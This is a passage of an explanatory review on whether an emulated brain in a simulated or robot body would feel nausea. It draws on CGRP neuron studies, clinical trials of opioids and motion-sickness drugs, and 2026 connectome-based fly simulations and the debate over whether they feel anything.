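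Zhang and colleagues describe the CGRP neurons as a general alarm. A burnt paw and a poisoned meal require different responses, but a cell that reacts to both cannot signal which has happened. That information presumably travels by other routes. For example, pain signals also reach the cortex through the thalamus, without passing through the parabrachial nucleus.

(Experiments that inject CGRP into the body are a different matter. *Comparing the impact of systemic pituitary adenylate-cyclase-activating polypeptide (PACAP)* reports that such injections change how a mouse's tail warms during motion and make females sway more, but the peptide then acts in many places at once.)

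### Would silencing the alarm remove both?

The evidence suggests that silencing an emulation's CGRP neurons would probably reduce the distress of pain and nausea, and the fear that each leaves behind, but neither would disappear entirely.

In the experiments on lithium chloride and on the vestibular route, blocking cells in the parabrachial nucleus weakened flavour avoidance without abolishing it. The remaining avoidance may have come partly from cells that the researchers failed to silence and partly from other routes. The emulation would also still have its connection to the periaqueductal grey, so it might still stagger. With the thalamic route working, it could presumably still feel that its hand was burning, even if it minded less.

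The weaker avoidance could mean that the mice felt less sick, or that they felt just as sick but failed to learn from the experience. In rodents, taste signals also pass through the parabrachial nucleus, and Wan and colleagues inhibited its excitatory cells in general rather than the CGRP neurons alone. The mice may therefore have had trouble tasting the drink, which would make it harder to learn to avoid it. In monkeys, and probably in people, taste signals bypass this nucleus, so a map of a mouse's brainstem may not fit a human emulation in every detail. Researchers could at least ask a human emulation whether the nausea had gone or had only stopped mattering.

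The losses would go beyond pain and nausea. Campos and colleagues found that the CGRP neurons become active as a mouse gets full, and that silencing them made mice less wary of unfamiliar food and less afraid of a sound that had come before shocks. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2017 that mice with these neurons silenced were slow to wake when carbon dioxide built up. An emulation with these neurons silenced might overeat, ignore warnings and sleep through suffocation. Some of this would be harmless in a virtual body that needs neither food nor air, but an emulation in a robot body, which can be crushed or burned, could seriously damage itself if it had stopped learning from danger.

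Intervening earlier in the pathway would be more selective. Silencing the vestibular cells that project to the nucleus of the solitary tract, or blocking the CCK signal, should reduce motion-induced nausea without affecting pain or the response to poison. An engineer could reduce pain separately by turning down the simulated receptors in the body software. No one has shown that blocking either vestibular route alone removes all the nausea. The CCK and cerebellin-2 cells are different populations, so an engineer would probably have to block both.

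## Drug trials: what painkillers and antiemetics do to motion-induced nausea

Drugs are the nearest substitute for silencing a chosen type of cell in a seasick passenger, which nobody can do. Each drug blocks or activates particular receptors, and the people who take it can say how they feel.

### An opioid that makes head movements sickening

The most direct test of a painkiller is a Munich experiment by Lehnen and colleagues, reported in *Opioid-Induced Nausea Involves a Vestibular Problem Preventable by Head-Rest*. The researchers gave 36 healthy men a 45-minute infusion of remifentanil, an opioid that acts and wears off within minutes. None of the men had felt sick during similar head movements before the infusion.

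The first ten men lay half upright during the infusion and felt no nausea. After half an hour, an experimenter bent them forward and back five times, about once a second. Seven became nauseous and three of them vomited. A longer infusion alone might have caused the nausea, so another ten men received the drug on two days, once with the movements and once without. On the day without movement, one man reported "a touch" of nausea. On the day with movement, seven gave ratings between 4 and 10, where 10 meant vomiting. For the last 16 men, the experimenter moved only the head, 20 times about each of three axes. Three of these men felt sick at rest and nine after the movements. Of all 36 men, four were nauseous while lying still and 23 (64 per cent) after moving.

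The researchers also measured the vestibulo-ocular reflex in the first 20 men. Its gain averaged 0.92 before the infusion, 0.60 during it and 0.91 afterwards. Once the infusion stopped, the remaining loss halved about every 5.3 minutes, roughly as fast as the body clears remifentanil.

Lehnen and colleagues propose that the drug distorts the inner ear's signal, so that during a head movement it no longer matches the other senses or what the brain expects. In Oman's notation, the drug changes S but not Ŝ. If the drop in gain reflects the canals' signal, a nod at 100 degrees per second would register as about 65 (0.60/0.92 = 0.65). The conflict would be −35, compared with −100 for the emulation, whose canals are stuck at rest. A conflict about a third as large as the emulation's may therefore have been enough to make most of these men sick within 60 movements.

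Among the ten men in the second group, the amount of gain lost did not predict nausea. The correlation was −0.20, so those who lost more were, if anything, slightly less nauseous. This result does not support the proposed mechanism, but the test could easily have missed a moderate link, because people vary so much in susceptibility and, with ten people, only a correlation beyond about 0.65 would have been statistically significant.

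The results could also mean that remifentanil made the brain's vomiting circuits more excitable, so that previously harmless movements became sickening. Showing a moving picture to people who keep their heads still could help separate the two explanations. The drug should make the picture more nauseating if it makes the vomiting circuits more excitable, but not if it weakens the canals, because weakened and healthy canals send the same signal when the head is still.

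The drug also made every man's eyes drift in a way that suggests it affected the cerebellum, which helps the brain predict the signals produced by a person's own head movements. A simulated opioid could therefore disturb an emulation's predictions even if its canals were frozen and produced no signal for the drug to weaken.

### Lying still and closing the eyes

If the nausea depends on the drug's effect on balance, it should fade as the drug wears off. Heuser, Schulz and colleagues (2016), in *A period of immobility after remifentanil administration protects from nausea*, tested this with 16 young women at high risk of nausea after surgery. The women received remifentanil for 30 minutes with their heads taped in place. An experimenter then bent them forward, backward and sideways, starting 5, 35 or 60 minutes after the infusion ended. Each woman was assigned the 5-minute delay in one session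 and one of the longer delays in another. One woman dropped out.

Median nausea fell from 5.0 to 2.0 in the group that waited 35 minutes and from 3.5 to 0.5 in the group that waited an hour. Only the second difference was statistically significant. If the reflex recovered at the same rate as in the Munich men, about 1 per cent of the loss should have remained after 35 minutes, yet the women still gave a median rating of 2. The paper reports no session without the drug, so the movements themselves may have been slightly sickening. If they weren't, some of the nausea must have had a cause that outlasted the change in the reflex.

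In a second experiment, Heuser, Schulz and colleagues (*Preventing opioid-induced nausea and vomiting*, 2017) gave remifentanil to 14 men twice, once with a blindfold and once with their eyes open. Median nausea after ten bends was 1.5 with the blindfold and 2.5 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight men felt sick with the blindfold and nine without it. The researchers conclude that the important mismatch is probably between the canals, which the drug weakens, and the otoliths, which it does not weaken to the same degree. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest contribution from sight, but most of the nausea evidently did not depend on it.

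An emulation with working otoliths and frozen canals would have a similar but more severe mismatch. Closing its eyes might not help much, but keeping its head still probably would.

The nausea often fades in people who keep taking opioids. Heuser and colleagues (2016) reported nausea in 10 to 50 per cent of patients who start opioids for chronic pain, and noted that doctors can usually withdraw the antiemetic after a few days, whereas constipation generally needs continuing treatment. It is unknown whether these patients' reflexes recover while they are still on the drug or whether their brains adapt to a weaker reflex. Only the second would resemble how sailors recover from seasickness while at sea.

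### When opioids prevent vomiting

Several animal experiments found the opposite. Javid (2001), in *Opioid receptor involvement in the adaptation to motion sickness in Suncus murinus*, gave musk shrews morphine before shaking them from side to side once a second. The morphine reduced vomiting, and the higher dose reduced it more. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished this protection, and in shrews given both drugs, the morphine itself caused vomiting.

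Javid then repeated the motion every two days for 11 sessions. Shrews given salt water or a low dose of naloxone vomited less as the sessions went on. Those given a high dose before each later session did not improve significantly. The brain's own opioids may therefore help the sickness fade, so an emulation that left out the opioid system because its virtual body would never be injured might also habituate more slowly. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one species and a high dose of naloxone can have other effects.

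Lucot (2016), in *Effects of naloxone on motion sickness in cats*, found that even low doses of naloxone increased the number of vomiting episodes and made them last longer. Fentanyl, an opioid related to remifentanil, shortened them. Neither drug changed the cats' scores on a scale of other symptoms, though Lucot considered the scale of little value. The cats given fentanyl may have felt just as ill while vomiting more briefly.

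Dose explains part of the disagreement. In *The neuropharmacology of loperamide-induced emesis in the ferret*, Bhandari, Bingham and Andrews (1992) injected ferrets with loperamide, an opioid taken for diarrhoea. Every animal vomited at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, and none did at ten times that dose. A drug with only one effect would not normally stop causing vomiting at a higher dose.

Where opioids act probably explains why their effect depends on dose. According to *Mechanisms of Nausea and Vomiting*, removing the area postrema stopped ferrets from vomiting after loperamide, while cutting the vagus nerve did not. The area postrema lies outside the blood-brain barrier, so even a low dose reaches it. A higher dose could also reach circuits deeper in the brainstem and suppress the vomiting reflex there. Costello and Borison found a similar pattern with morphine in cats in 1977 and called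 it a "self-blockade" of vomiting. Naloxone removed the blockade, as it later did in Javid's shrews.

An opioid can therefore cause vomiting through the area postrema, prevent it deeper in the brainstem, and create a sensory conflict when the head moves. Which effect is strongest would depend on the drug, the dose and the species. The Munich experiments measured nausea in people, while the animal experiments mainly counted vomiting, so both could be right even at equivalent doses. An opioid might stop a seasick person from vomiting while making the nausea worse. The Munich results are more relevant to an emulation without a stomach.

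### Painkillers that act outside the brain

Opioids act in so many parts of the body that they are a poor test of whether pain relief itself affects nausea. Suzetrigine is a better test because it blocks NaV1.8, a sodium channel found mainly in nerve fibres outside the brain. NaV1.8 is closely related to the channel that fails in some people born unable to feel pain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain.

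*From ion channel biology to clinical practice* describes two trials that compared the painkiller suzetrigine with a placebo and with the opioid hydrocodone plus paracetamol. Patients took the drugs for 48 hours after bunion surgery or a tummy tuck. Suzetrigine relieved pain better than the placebo, but not significantly better than the opioid combination. Fewer patients had nausea or vomiting with suzetrigine than with the opioid combination, and the 2026 review *Suzetrigine* puts the difference at about 40 per cent.

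That does not make suzetrigine a treatment for nausea. Suppose 30 of 100 patients felt sick on the opioid combination and 18 of 100 on suzetrigine (invented numbers with the right ratio). Perhaps 18 in 100 would have felt sick after the operation anyway, and the opioid caused the other 12 cases. Comparing suzetrigine with a placebo is more informative, but that research also focuses mainly on pain. For example, *Suzetrigine (a NaV1.8 inhibitor) versus placebo for acute postoperative pain* (Alvarez-Aguilar and Picado-Loaiza, 2026) pooled such trials with pain after 24 hours as the primary outcome and side effects as a secondary one.

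These patients were recovering from surgery and were not exposed to motion as part of the trials. There seems to be no published trial of suzetrigine against motion sickness. Such a trial would be easy to run and would come close to testing an emulation whose body software had turned down its pain receptors. The drug would probably make no difference, because signals from the balance organs do not travel along pain fibres. However, many fibres of the vagus nerve also contain NaV1.8, so the drug could conceivably dull nausea that starts in the gut.

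### Scopolamine and the antihistamines

*The Neurophysiology and Treatment of Motion Sickness* (2018), a clinical review, recommends scopolamine and antihistamines that act on the brain. These are the established drugs for motion sickness, and none of them is a painkiller. Scopolamine, also called hyoscine, blocks one family of receptors for acetylcholine, a signalling molecule used in the vestibular nuclei and many other parts of the brain.

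Reid, Palmer and colleagues (2000) measured how much motion 16 healthy volunteers needed before they felt moderate nausea. Each volunteer tried four treatments in random order, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Volunteers could stand significantly more motion after taking scopolamine than after placebo. This is good evidence that the drug delays nausea itself as well as vomiting.

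Scopolamine can apparently relieve nausea without removing the false sense of motion. Pyykkö, Schalén and Jäntti tested scopolamine skin patches on 16 people. The subjects tilted their heads while spinning, which causes nausea, and had an ear warmed or cooled, which causes vertigo. One patch reduced the nausea, but it took two to reduce the vertigo significantly. Dimenhydrinate, an antihistamine sold as Dramamine, reduced both, and reduced nausea slightly more than one patch did. An emulation given simulated scopolamine might likewise feel better while still misjudging how it was moving.

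Calming the stomach seems to be less useful. In *Effects of ginger on motion sickness susceptibility and gastric function*, volunteers made about 147 more head movements on a rotating chair after scopolamine than after a placebo. Ginger partly corrected the abnormally fast stomach rhythm that motion had caused but did not protect the volunteers from sickness. The disturbed rhythm may result mostly from the sickness, in which case leaving out a virtual stomach would not prevent nausea.

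Scopolamine also relieves nausea from opioids given around the time of surgery, according to *Exploring the Evolving Role of Scopolamine in Pharmacotherapy*. That fits the Munich explanation, although scopolamine acts so widely that it might work for other reasons. The review lists sedation, blurred vision, dry mouth, hallucinations and memory impairment among scopolamine's side effects.

Scopolamine may have another drawback for anyone who has to live with the motion. The 2016 paper by Heuser and colleagues cites evidence that the drug slows habituation. That wouldn't matter to a passenger on a two-hour ferry, but an emulation with a persistent fault might feel better each day and take longer to adapt. Its operators could keep the drug for the worst hours, or give it while they repaired the software.

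Sedation also makes these drugs hard to assess. Motion alone can cause drowsiness and apathy, known as sopite syndrome, and *The Neurophysiology and Treatment of Motion Sickness* warns that people may not notice they have it. If a drug removed the nausea but left someone listless, there would be no way to tell whether the motion or the drug had caused the listlessness.

Antihistamines have long been used against nausea, but how they work is not fully understood. Researchers usually assume that they calm the brain's vomiting circuits by blocking histamine. *Brain Activation by H1 Antihistamines Challenges Conventional View of Their Mechanism*, a study in musk shrews, found that such drugs also activate brain cells, which is hard to explain if they work only by calming. Nobody knows which receptors would be enough to reproduce an antihistamine's benefit in an emulation, so an engineer would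 probably have to simulate the drug's effect on the whole brain model.

Some of these drugs may work by weakening the canals' signal. Weerts, Vanspauwen and colleagues (2014), in *Space Motion Sickness Countermeasures*, hypothesized that this would relieve space sickness and tested drug combinations containing antihistamines. Their hypothesis is compatible with the remifentanil results, in which a drug that weakened the canals' signal made people sick, because the effect depends on whether the canals and otoliths already disagree. In weightlessness, or when somebody tilts their head in a rotating room, the canals signal a turn that doesn't match the otoliths' signal, so weakening the canals' signal reduces the conflict. During an ordinary nod on Earth, the two agree, and weakening only one creates a conflict. Weakening the canals' signal could help an emulation if its software exaggerated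 turns, but would do nothing if the canals were stuck at rest.

### Why a chemotherapy drug does little at sea

Ondansetron and related drugs greatly reduce vomiting after chemotherapy by blocking 5-HT3 receptors, which respond to serotonin. Many chemotherapy drugs damage the lining of the gut, where certain cells then release serotonin. The serotonin activates 5-HT3 receptors on the endings of the vagus nerve, which sends a signal to the brainstem. Ondansetron blocks this signal near its source.

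Injected serotonin makes musk shrews vomit, as Naylor and Javid (2002) showed in *The effect of serotonin and serotonin receptor antagonists on motion sickness*. 5-HT3 blockers counter serotonin's effects on the vagus, but they can do little for motion sickness because motion signals enter the brain through the vestibular nerve instead. The drugs also failed to stop loperamide from making ferrets vomit in experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, so motion is not the only trigger they fail to block.

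*High dose ondansetron for reducing motion sickness in highly susceptible subjects* tested 60 people, who took ondansetron, dimenhydrinate or a placebo and then moved their heads while rotating at 20 revolutions per minute, twice the speed of the fastest Pensacola room. Ondansetron did no better than the placebo, but neither did dimenhydrinate, which had worked in Pyykkö and colleagues' Finnish and Swedish volunteers. The motion may have been too strong for either drug, so the trial is weaker evidence against ondansetron than it looks. Reid and colleagues provide a better test, because scopolamine worked in their volunteers while a combination of ondansetron and another antiemetic did not.

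In an emulation without a simulated gut, ondansetron would have even less to act on.

### Tradipitant: less vomiting, the same nausea

On 30 December 2025 the FDA approved tradipitant, sold as Nereus, to prevent vomiting caused by motion. *Small-Molecule Drugs Approved by the FDA in 2025* calls it the first new drug for motion sickness since the scopolamine patch in 1979. Tradipitant blocks NK1 receptors, which respond to the signalling molecule substance P.

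Pain fibres release substance P in the spinal cord, and in the 1990s drug companies expected blockers of its main receptor, NK1, to become a new class of painkiller. The blockers relieved pain in animals but largely failed to do so in people. Doctors now use them mainly against vomiting, which also involves substance P.

The approval rested mainly on two trials in American coastal waters, with 681 adults who had a history of motion sickness. About an hour before a boat trip of two to four and a half hours, each took one dose of tradipitant or a placebo. Every half hour, they recorded whether they had vomited and rated their nausea from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe). The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* gives these results:

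| | Placebo | 85 mg | 170 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: vomited | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| First trial: average worst nausea | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Second trial: vomited | 38% | 18% | 10% |
| Second trial: average worst nausea | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Tradipitant cut vomiting by half or more, but it did not significantly reduce nausea in either trial. In the first trial, described in detail in *Motion Syros* (Polymeropoulos, Kiely and colleagues, 2025), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher dose's effect on nausea ran from a reduction of 0.40 points to an increase of 0.24 on a five-point scale. Even the largest reduction in that range is less than half a point, so too few participants cannot be the whole explanation. A questionnaire covering all the symptoms of motion sickness also showed no benefit.

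Polymeropoulos and colleagues, who work for the drug's maker, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, suggest that vomiting may have temporarily relieved nausea in the placebo group, hiding the drug's effect. This is possible, but the trial compared each person's worst nausea rating during the trip, so relief after vomiting could have affected the result only by keeping nausea from rising above its earlier peak.

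They also report that tradipitant reduced "severe nausea and vomiting" from 38 to 18 per cent. A person had to have both to be counted, so a drug that prevented only vomiting would also lower this figure. Because most people who vomited also had severe nausea (46 of 54 on the placebo and 44 of 46 on tradipitant), the combined measure adds almost nothing to the figures for vomiting.

*Tradipitant in the Treatment of Motion Sickness* (Polymeropoulos, Czeisler and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier trial with 126 people on the Pacific, which had much the same outcome. About 18 per cent vomited on the drug and 40 per cent on the placebo, again without a clear effect on nausea alone. A different NK1 blocker failed to delay nausea in Reid and colleagues' volunteers, and Lucot found that an NK1 blocker shortened retching and vomiting in cats. The simplest explanation for these results is that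 NK1 blockers act late in the pathway, on the brainstem circuits that organise vomiting, and do not affect the circuits that produce the feeling of nausea. In scans cited by the FDA, repeated doses of tradipitant occupied up to 93 per cent of the NK1 receptors in the frontal cortex, so the drug does reach the higher brain.

Tradipitant helps travellers by reducing vomiting. In their independent review, *Tradipitant (Nereus) for the Prevention of Motion Sickness*, Feng and Bergeson (2026) calculate that it prevents vomiting in one of every three to five people who take it. They also note that nobody has compared it directly with the older drugs, which cost far less. A capsule of tradipitant costs $85, and 12 tablets of dimenhydrinate cost under $10. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, stresses that the approval does not cover nausea, which is the more common symptom.

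Simulated tradipitant would probably not help an emulation. If the virtual body could not vomit, the drug would suppress a reflex that had no effect anyway; otherwise, it might do harm by hiding the most visible sign that the emulation felt sick.

### How patients weigh nausea against pain

A designer who can fix only one problem at a time needs to know how bad nausea is compared with pain. In the second Munich group, all seven men who became nauseous after moving called nausea the drug's worst effect, ahead of itching, slow breathing and difficulty swallowing. But none of them was in pain, so their answers don't show how nausea compares with it.

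In 1999 Macario and colleagues asked patients before surgery which complications they most wanted to avoid. They ranked vomiting first, followed by gagging on the breathing tube, pain from the incision, and nausea. Lehnen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patients would accept some pain to avoid vomiting. In 2001 Gan and colleagues asked surgical patients how much they would pay for a drug that completely prevented nausea and vomiting. The typical answer was $56, but patients who had just vomited offered about $100.

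Macario's patients may have ranked vomiting as worse than pain partly because retching hurts when you have a fresh wound. That reason would not apply to an uninjured emulation, especially one that could not vomit. Nausea alone is the more relevant comparison, and the patients ranked it as slightly less bad than pain. They were also imagining hours of nausea with nurses nearby, whereas an emulation might be nauseated for days in a body it could not leave.

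These rankings are averages, but an emulated person could say whether the pain or the nausea was worse. Without that answer, an operator should not assume that relieving pain is worth any amount of nausea. An emulation given a simulated opioid for a sore virtual knee might feel sick when it walked, and might well prefer the knee pain to the nausea.

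## Simulated brains in simulated bodies today

No one has emulated a person yet, and the closest working systems are models of a fruit fly's nervous system. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described detailed simulated fly bodies, but the controllers that moved them were simpler than the best fly brain models. In 2026 several groups connected fly brain models to simulated bodies.

### Eon Systems' fly

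In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly's brain model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model is based on a connectome, a map of which neurons in a real fly's brain connect to which, and by how many synapses. The virtual fly's body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator.

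The software computes the brain's response to the current sensory input, simulates 15 milliseconds of movement, and then updates the senses, so movement feeds back into sensation. The fly can taste with its legs and mouthparts, smell, and feel the virtual dust on its antennae. It also has vision, which Eon Systems calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. In its account, the company mentions no sense of balance or of where the legs are.

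The brain model also doesn't control the legs directly. A few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body set the fly's speed and direction, and a separate controller, trained to imitate walking flies, generates the steps. When the fly turns, the brain model receives no signal of the turn from a balance organ or a leg joint. Neurons in this kind of model don't fire without input, so the missing senses are more like the dead balance organs of the men in the Atlantic storm than like an inner ear stuck at its resting rate.

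### The male fly's map

On 3 September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their partners published a map of the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the count as 166,700 neurons. Unlike Eon's map, which covered only the brain, it includes the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, where nerves from the legs and balance organs arrive.

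A fly's balance organs are its halteres, a pair of tiny modified hindwings that beat during flight and act as gyroscopes. Dickerson, de Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Flies Regulate Wing Motion via Active Control of a Dual-Function Gyroscope*, showed that the halteres have small muscles that receive visual input. What a fly sees can therefore change the signals from its balance organs at their source.

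Hobbyists soon connected the new map to games. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reports versions for Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a Minecraft version by graduate student Evan Sinclair Smith. In it, game events become input to the model, and the model's activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food.

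Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with public source code do not complete the path from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), the documentation of another hobby project, adds that the Doom and Mario 64 flies get no return signal from a body. Their picture may still change as the player moves, but they have no balance organs to provide signals that could match or conflict with it.

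Researchers have built more complete loops between simulated brains and bodies. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used an earlier map of a female fly and gave the network only smell and the sight of approaching objects. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine virtual arenas. When they replayed its leg commands without sensory feedback, from a slightly rotated start, it reached 2 per cent.

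In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both the male and the female map with more senses than anyone else, including halteres. But the visual input came from a simulation in which the fly stood still, and the leg sense was off while a separate controller controlled the walking. When the fly turned as it walked, the scene it saw therefore didn't shift to match.

| System | Senses supplied | Missing or faulty | Does movement change the input? |
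|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's fly | Taste, smell, touch, some vision | Balance, leg position | Yes, every 15 ms |
| Doom and Mario 64 flies | Vision | Balance, leg position | No return signal from a body |
| Minnick and colleagues | Smell, approaching objects | Balance, leg position, taste, touch | Yes, every 50 ms |
| Muñoz Arias, walking | Vision, smell, taste, touch | Leg sense off, picture from a motionless fly | For smell, taste and touch |
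| Muñoz Arias, flying | Balance, vision | Picture from a motionless fly | For balance |
| Webcam and walking machine | Vision, balance, leg movement | Smell, touch | For balance and legs, apparently not vision |

In Muñoz Arias's flying model, the halteres, a fly's balance organs, produced signals that opposed a roll when those signals did not affect the fly's movement. When the signals did affect its movement, they failed to correct a push, and the fly tipped over within about a quarter of a second unless another controller flew it. So even the best-equipped fly model cannot yet use its balance organs to stay stable in flight.

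### A webcam and a walking machine

*Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a simulation of the male map that runs on a desktop computer. A webcam supplies vision, with each half of the picture going to a different eye. The model's leg neurons drive a small walking machine. The machine's gyroscope readings stimulate the model's haltere nerves, and the actual speeds of its motors stimulate the neurons that sense leg movement.

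The camera is apparently not mounted on the machine. It connects to the computer by USB, while the machine communicates with the computer over a network and sends back only its rotation, acceleration and motor speeds. According to the project's description, these readings are the only feedback. A camera on the machine would also provide feedback, because its picture would shift with every step.

If the camera stays on the desk, the model's visual input comes from the desk and its balance input from the machine, so the two would match only by coincidence. If the machine turns at 60 degrees per second, the haltere nerves receive a signal of the turn but the picture stays still, much as it does for someone reading in a car. If a person walks past the camera while the machine stands still, the picture moves but the gyroscope registers nothing, as in a driving simulator without a moving platform.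 Mounting the camera on the machine would remove most of the mismatch.

The speed of the computer causes a different fault. The software simulates the fly's nervous system in steps of 20 milliseconds. On the main processor each step takes about 85 milliseconds, so the brain runs at 0.23 times real speed while the machine moves in real time. When the machine turns through 90 degrees in one second, only 0.23 seconds pass for the model. If the software passes on the speed unchanged, the turn that reaches the halteres adds up to

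90 × 0.23 ≈ 21 degrees.

The software could correct the total by dividing the speed by 0.23, but the model would then receive a turn of about 390 degrees per second, which is how fast its body turns relative to the model's own clock.

Running the brain model slowly in a robot would contradict whatever the brain predicted from its own commands, since a command that lasts one second in the brain keeps the motors going for more than four. It wouldn't by itself make vision and balance disagree, because both are slowed equally. With a graphics card the model can run at 1.46 times real speed, and unless the software holds it to real time, the motors would stop too early instead. A fully virtual body like that of Eon's fly avoids the problem because the simulated physics can wait for the brain, however slow the computer is, but a human emulation in a robot body would not have that protection.

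### The digital sphinx

A lifelike walk, like the one in Eon's video, is poor evidence for a brain model. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a "digital sphinx", which eLife published in August 2026. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked realistically.

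The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who thinks that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the same body the way Eon connected its model. He says too little is public to tell whether Eon's model does better. Philip Shiu of Eon largely accepts this, saying that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

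Minnick and colleagues used fixed rules to connect the network to the body, which avoided the problem of a trained translator. The network with the real wiring reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 18 per cent for one with randomly rewired connections. This looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring matters.

Muñoz Arias's reconstruction of the experiment weakens it. The brain did not compute the turns towards the odour. A handwritten rule slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, multiplying their stride by

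1 − 0.8|e|v,

where e is the difference in smell between left and right, and v is a single number taken from the network, the balance between neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. When Muñoz Arias fixed v at 1, the intact network reached 23.5 of 32 sources on average and the shuffled one 22.9. The real wiring had helped mainly by supplying a suitable value of v.

Real flies extend their mouthparts when their feet touch sugar, but neither the male nor the female model did. The female model also never signalled an escape from an approaching object, possibly because the labelling of her left visual system is incomplete. A gap in the data could also explain why a model showed no sign of illness after spinning.

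### Why the flies give no evidence of nausea

All these brain models except the digital sphinx use nearly the same simple neuron. Its voltage v follows

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,

where v₀ is the resting voltage (−52 millivolts), τ is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. In Minnick and colleagues' version, each incoming spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection, upwards or downwards depending on the transmitter. One spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only through a connection of about 160 synapses. The models leave out most electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how neurons respond when an animal is hungry or aroused.

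These simplifications can produce activity that looks like lasting distress. In the webcam project, almost any stimulus sets off about 410 cells in the regions for smell and learning, which then fire 400 times a second and never stop, because this kind of model neuron does not tire. Minnick and colleagues found a similar loop, where two thirds of the cells that encode smells kept firing after the smell had gone. They trace it to connections that work largely through electrical synapses in real flies but are strong chemical synapses in their model. An observer looking only for activity that outlasts its cause would find it here, but it comes from a modelling error.

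With fixed connections, these models also cannot habituate, so they have no bearing on how long nausea lasts in a brain that learns.

Minnick and colleagues let one set of synapses learn. A reinforcement signal weakened the connections through which a smell normally leads to approach, as dopamine does in real flies. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before training, but afterwards they turned away and none reached it. This resembles the flavour avoidance that researchers use as a sign of nausea in mice, but Minnick's team imposed the reinforcement signal themselves, and nothing in the virtual body had made the fly ill. In the unaltered network, reinforcement without the odour caused almost the same avoidance, so the fly had not learned to associate the odour with the reinforcement. It did so only after the team reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

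Real insects can learn from illness. In 2010 Wright and colleagues showed that honeybees avoid an odour after eating a toxin with it. The bees learn separately from the toxin's bad taste, through dopamine, and from its effects after the meal, through serotonin. In 2014 Babin and colleagues found that fruit flies learn to avoid odours that accompanied infection with virulent bacteria. It is unknown whether these insects feel anything like nausea, and they have no counterpart of the mammalian brainstem circuits that link the inner ear to nausea. The experiments used toxins and bacteria, so they do not show that motion makes insects ill. Spinning real flies just after they smell a new odour would test this directly, and should be done before anyone makes claims about simulated flies.

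Flies have part of what the conflict theory requires. In 2015 Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon found that when a fly makes a rapid turn itself, some of its visual neurons receive signals suited to cancelling the expected movement of the image. Researchers could look for similar cancellation in a simulated fly, as Zobeiri and Cullen did in real monkeys. A neuron that responded only to imposed turns might carry a conflict signal, but it would not be evidence of nausea.

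### Uploads and feelings

Some people found the game demonstrations disturbing, and one Reddit user suggested that the makers were torturing the fly. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strongly or how fast they act, nor the electrical properties of each neuron. The simplest models therefore give all neurons the same properties and multiply every synapse count by the same constant. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome irrelevant.

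This is a strong argument against calling the models uploads. It is less conclusive about whether they are conscious, because even a bad copy of a fly's brain might in principle feel something, and philosophers disagree about what that would take. But people who worry about the fly usually worry because they think it is a copy. Braathen, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaned towards thinking that Eon's fly could feel pleasure and pain because the company had copied a fly's brain, but became much less confident after reading how the model worked.

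### A mammalian cerebellum on a robot

At least one model of part of a mammalian brain already receives a kind of vestibular input. In 2020, Naveros and colleagues connected a spiking-neuron model of the cerebellum to the humanoid robot iCub. The model received signals of the robot's head movements and learned to produce the vestibulo-ocular reflex as its synapses changed with experience. Supervising software kept the simulation in step with the robot's clock, which the webcam project's slower processor cannot do.

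This model is closer than the flies to the emulation in the virtual room, because it combines a head-motion signal with a circuit that can learn from errors. An experimenter could reduce the signal to 60 per cent and measure how long the reflex takes to recover. However, a cerebellum alone lacks the area postrema, nucleus of the solitary tract and parabrachial nucleus, so the experiment could measure adaptation but not nausea.

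## What an emulated mammal or human would probably undergo

The fly models have no counterpart of the brainstem circuits behind nausea, so predictions about an emulated mouse or person have to come from living animals and patients. They depend on an argument with four premises:

1. The brain model reproduces the circuits for balance and for nausea.
2. The signals from the emulation's body violate the expectations stored in that brain.
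3. The circuits respond to the violation as they would in the living animal.
4. Somebody feels that response as nausea.

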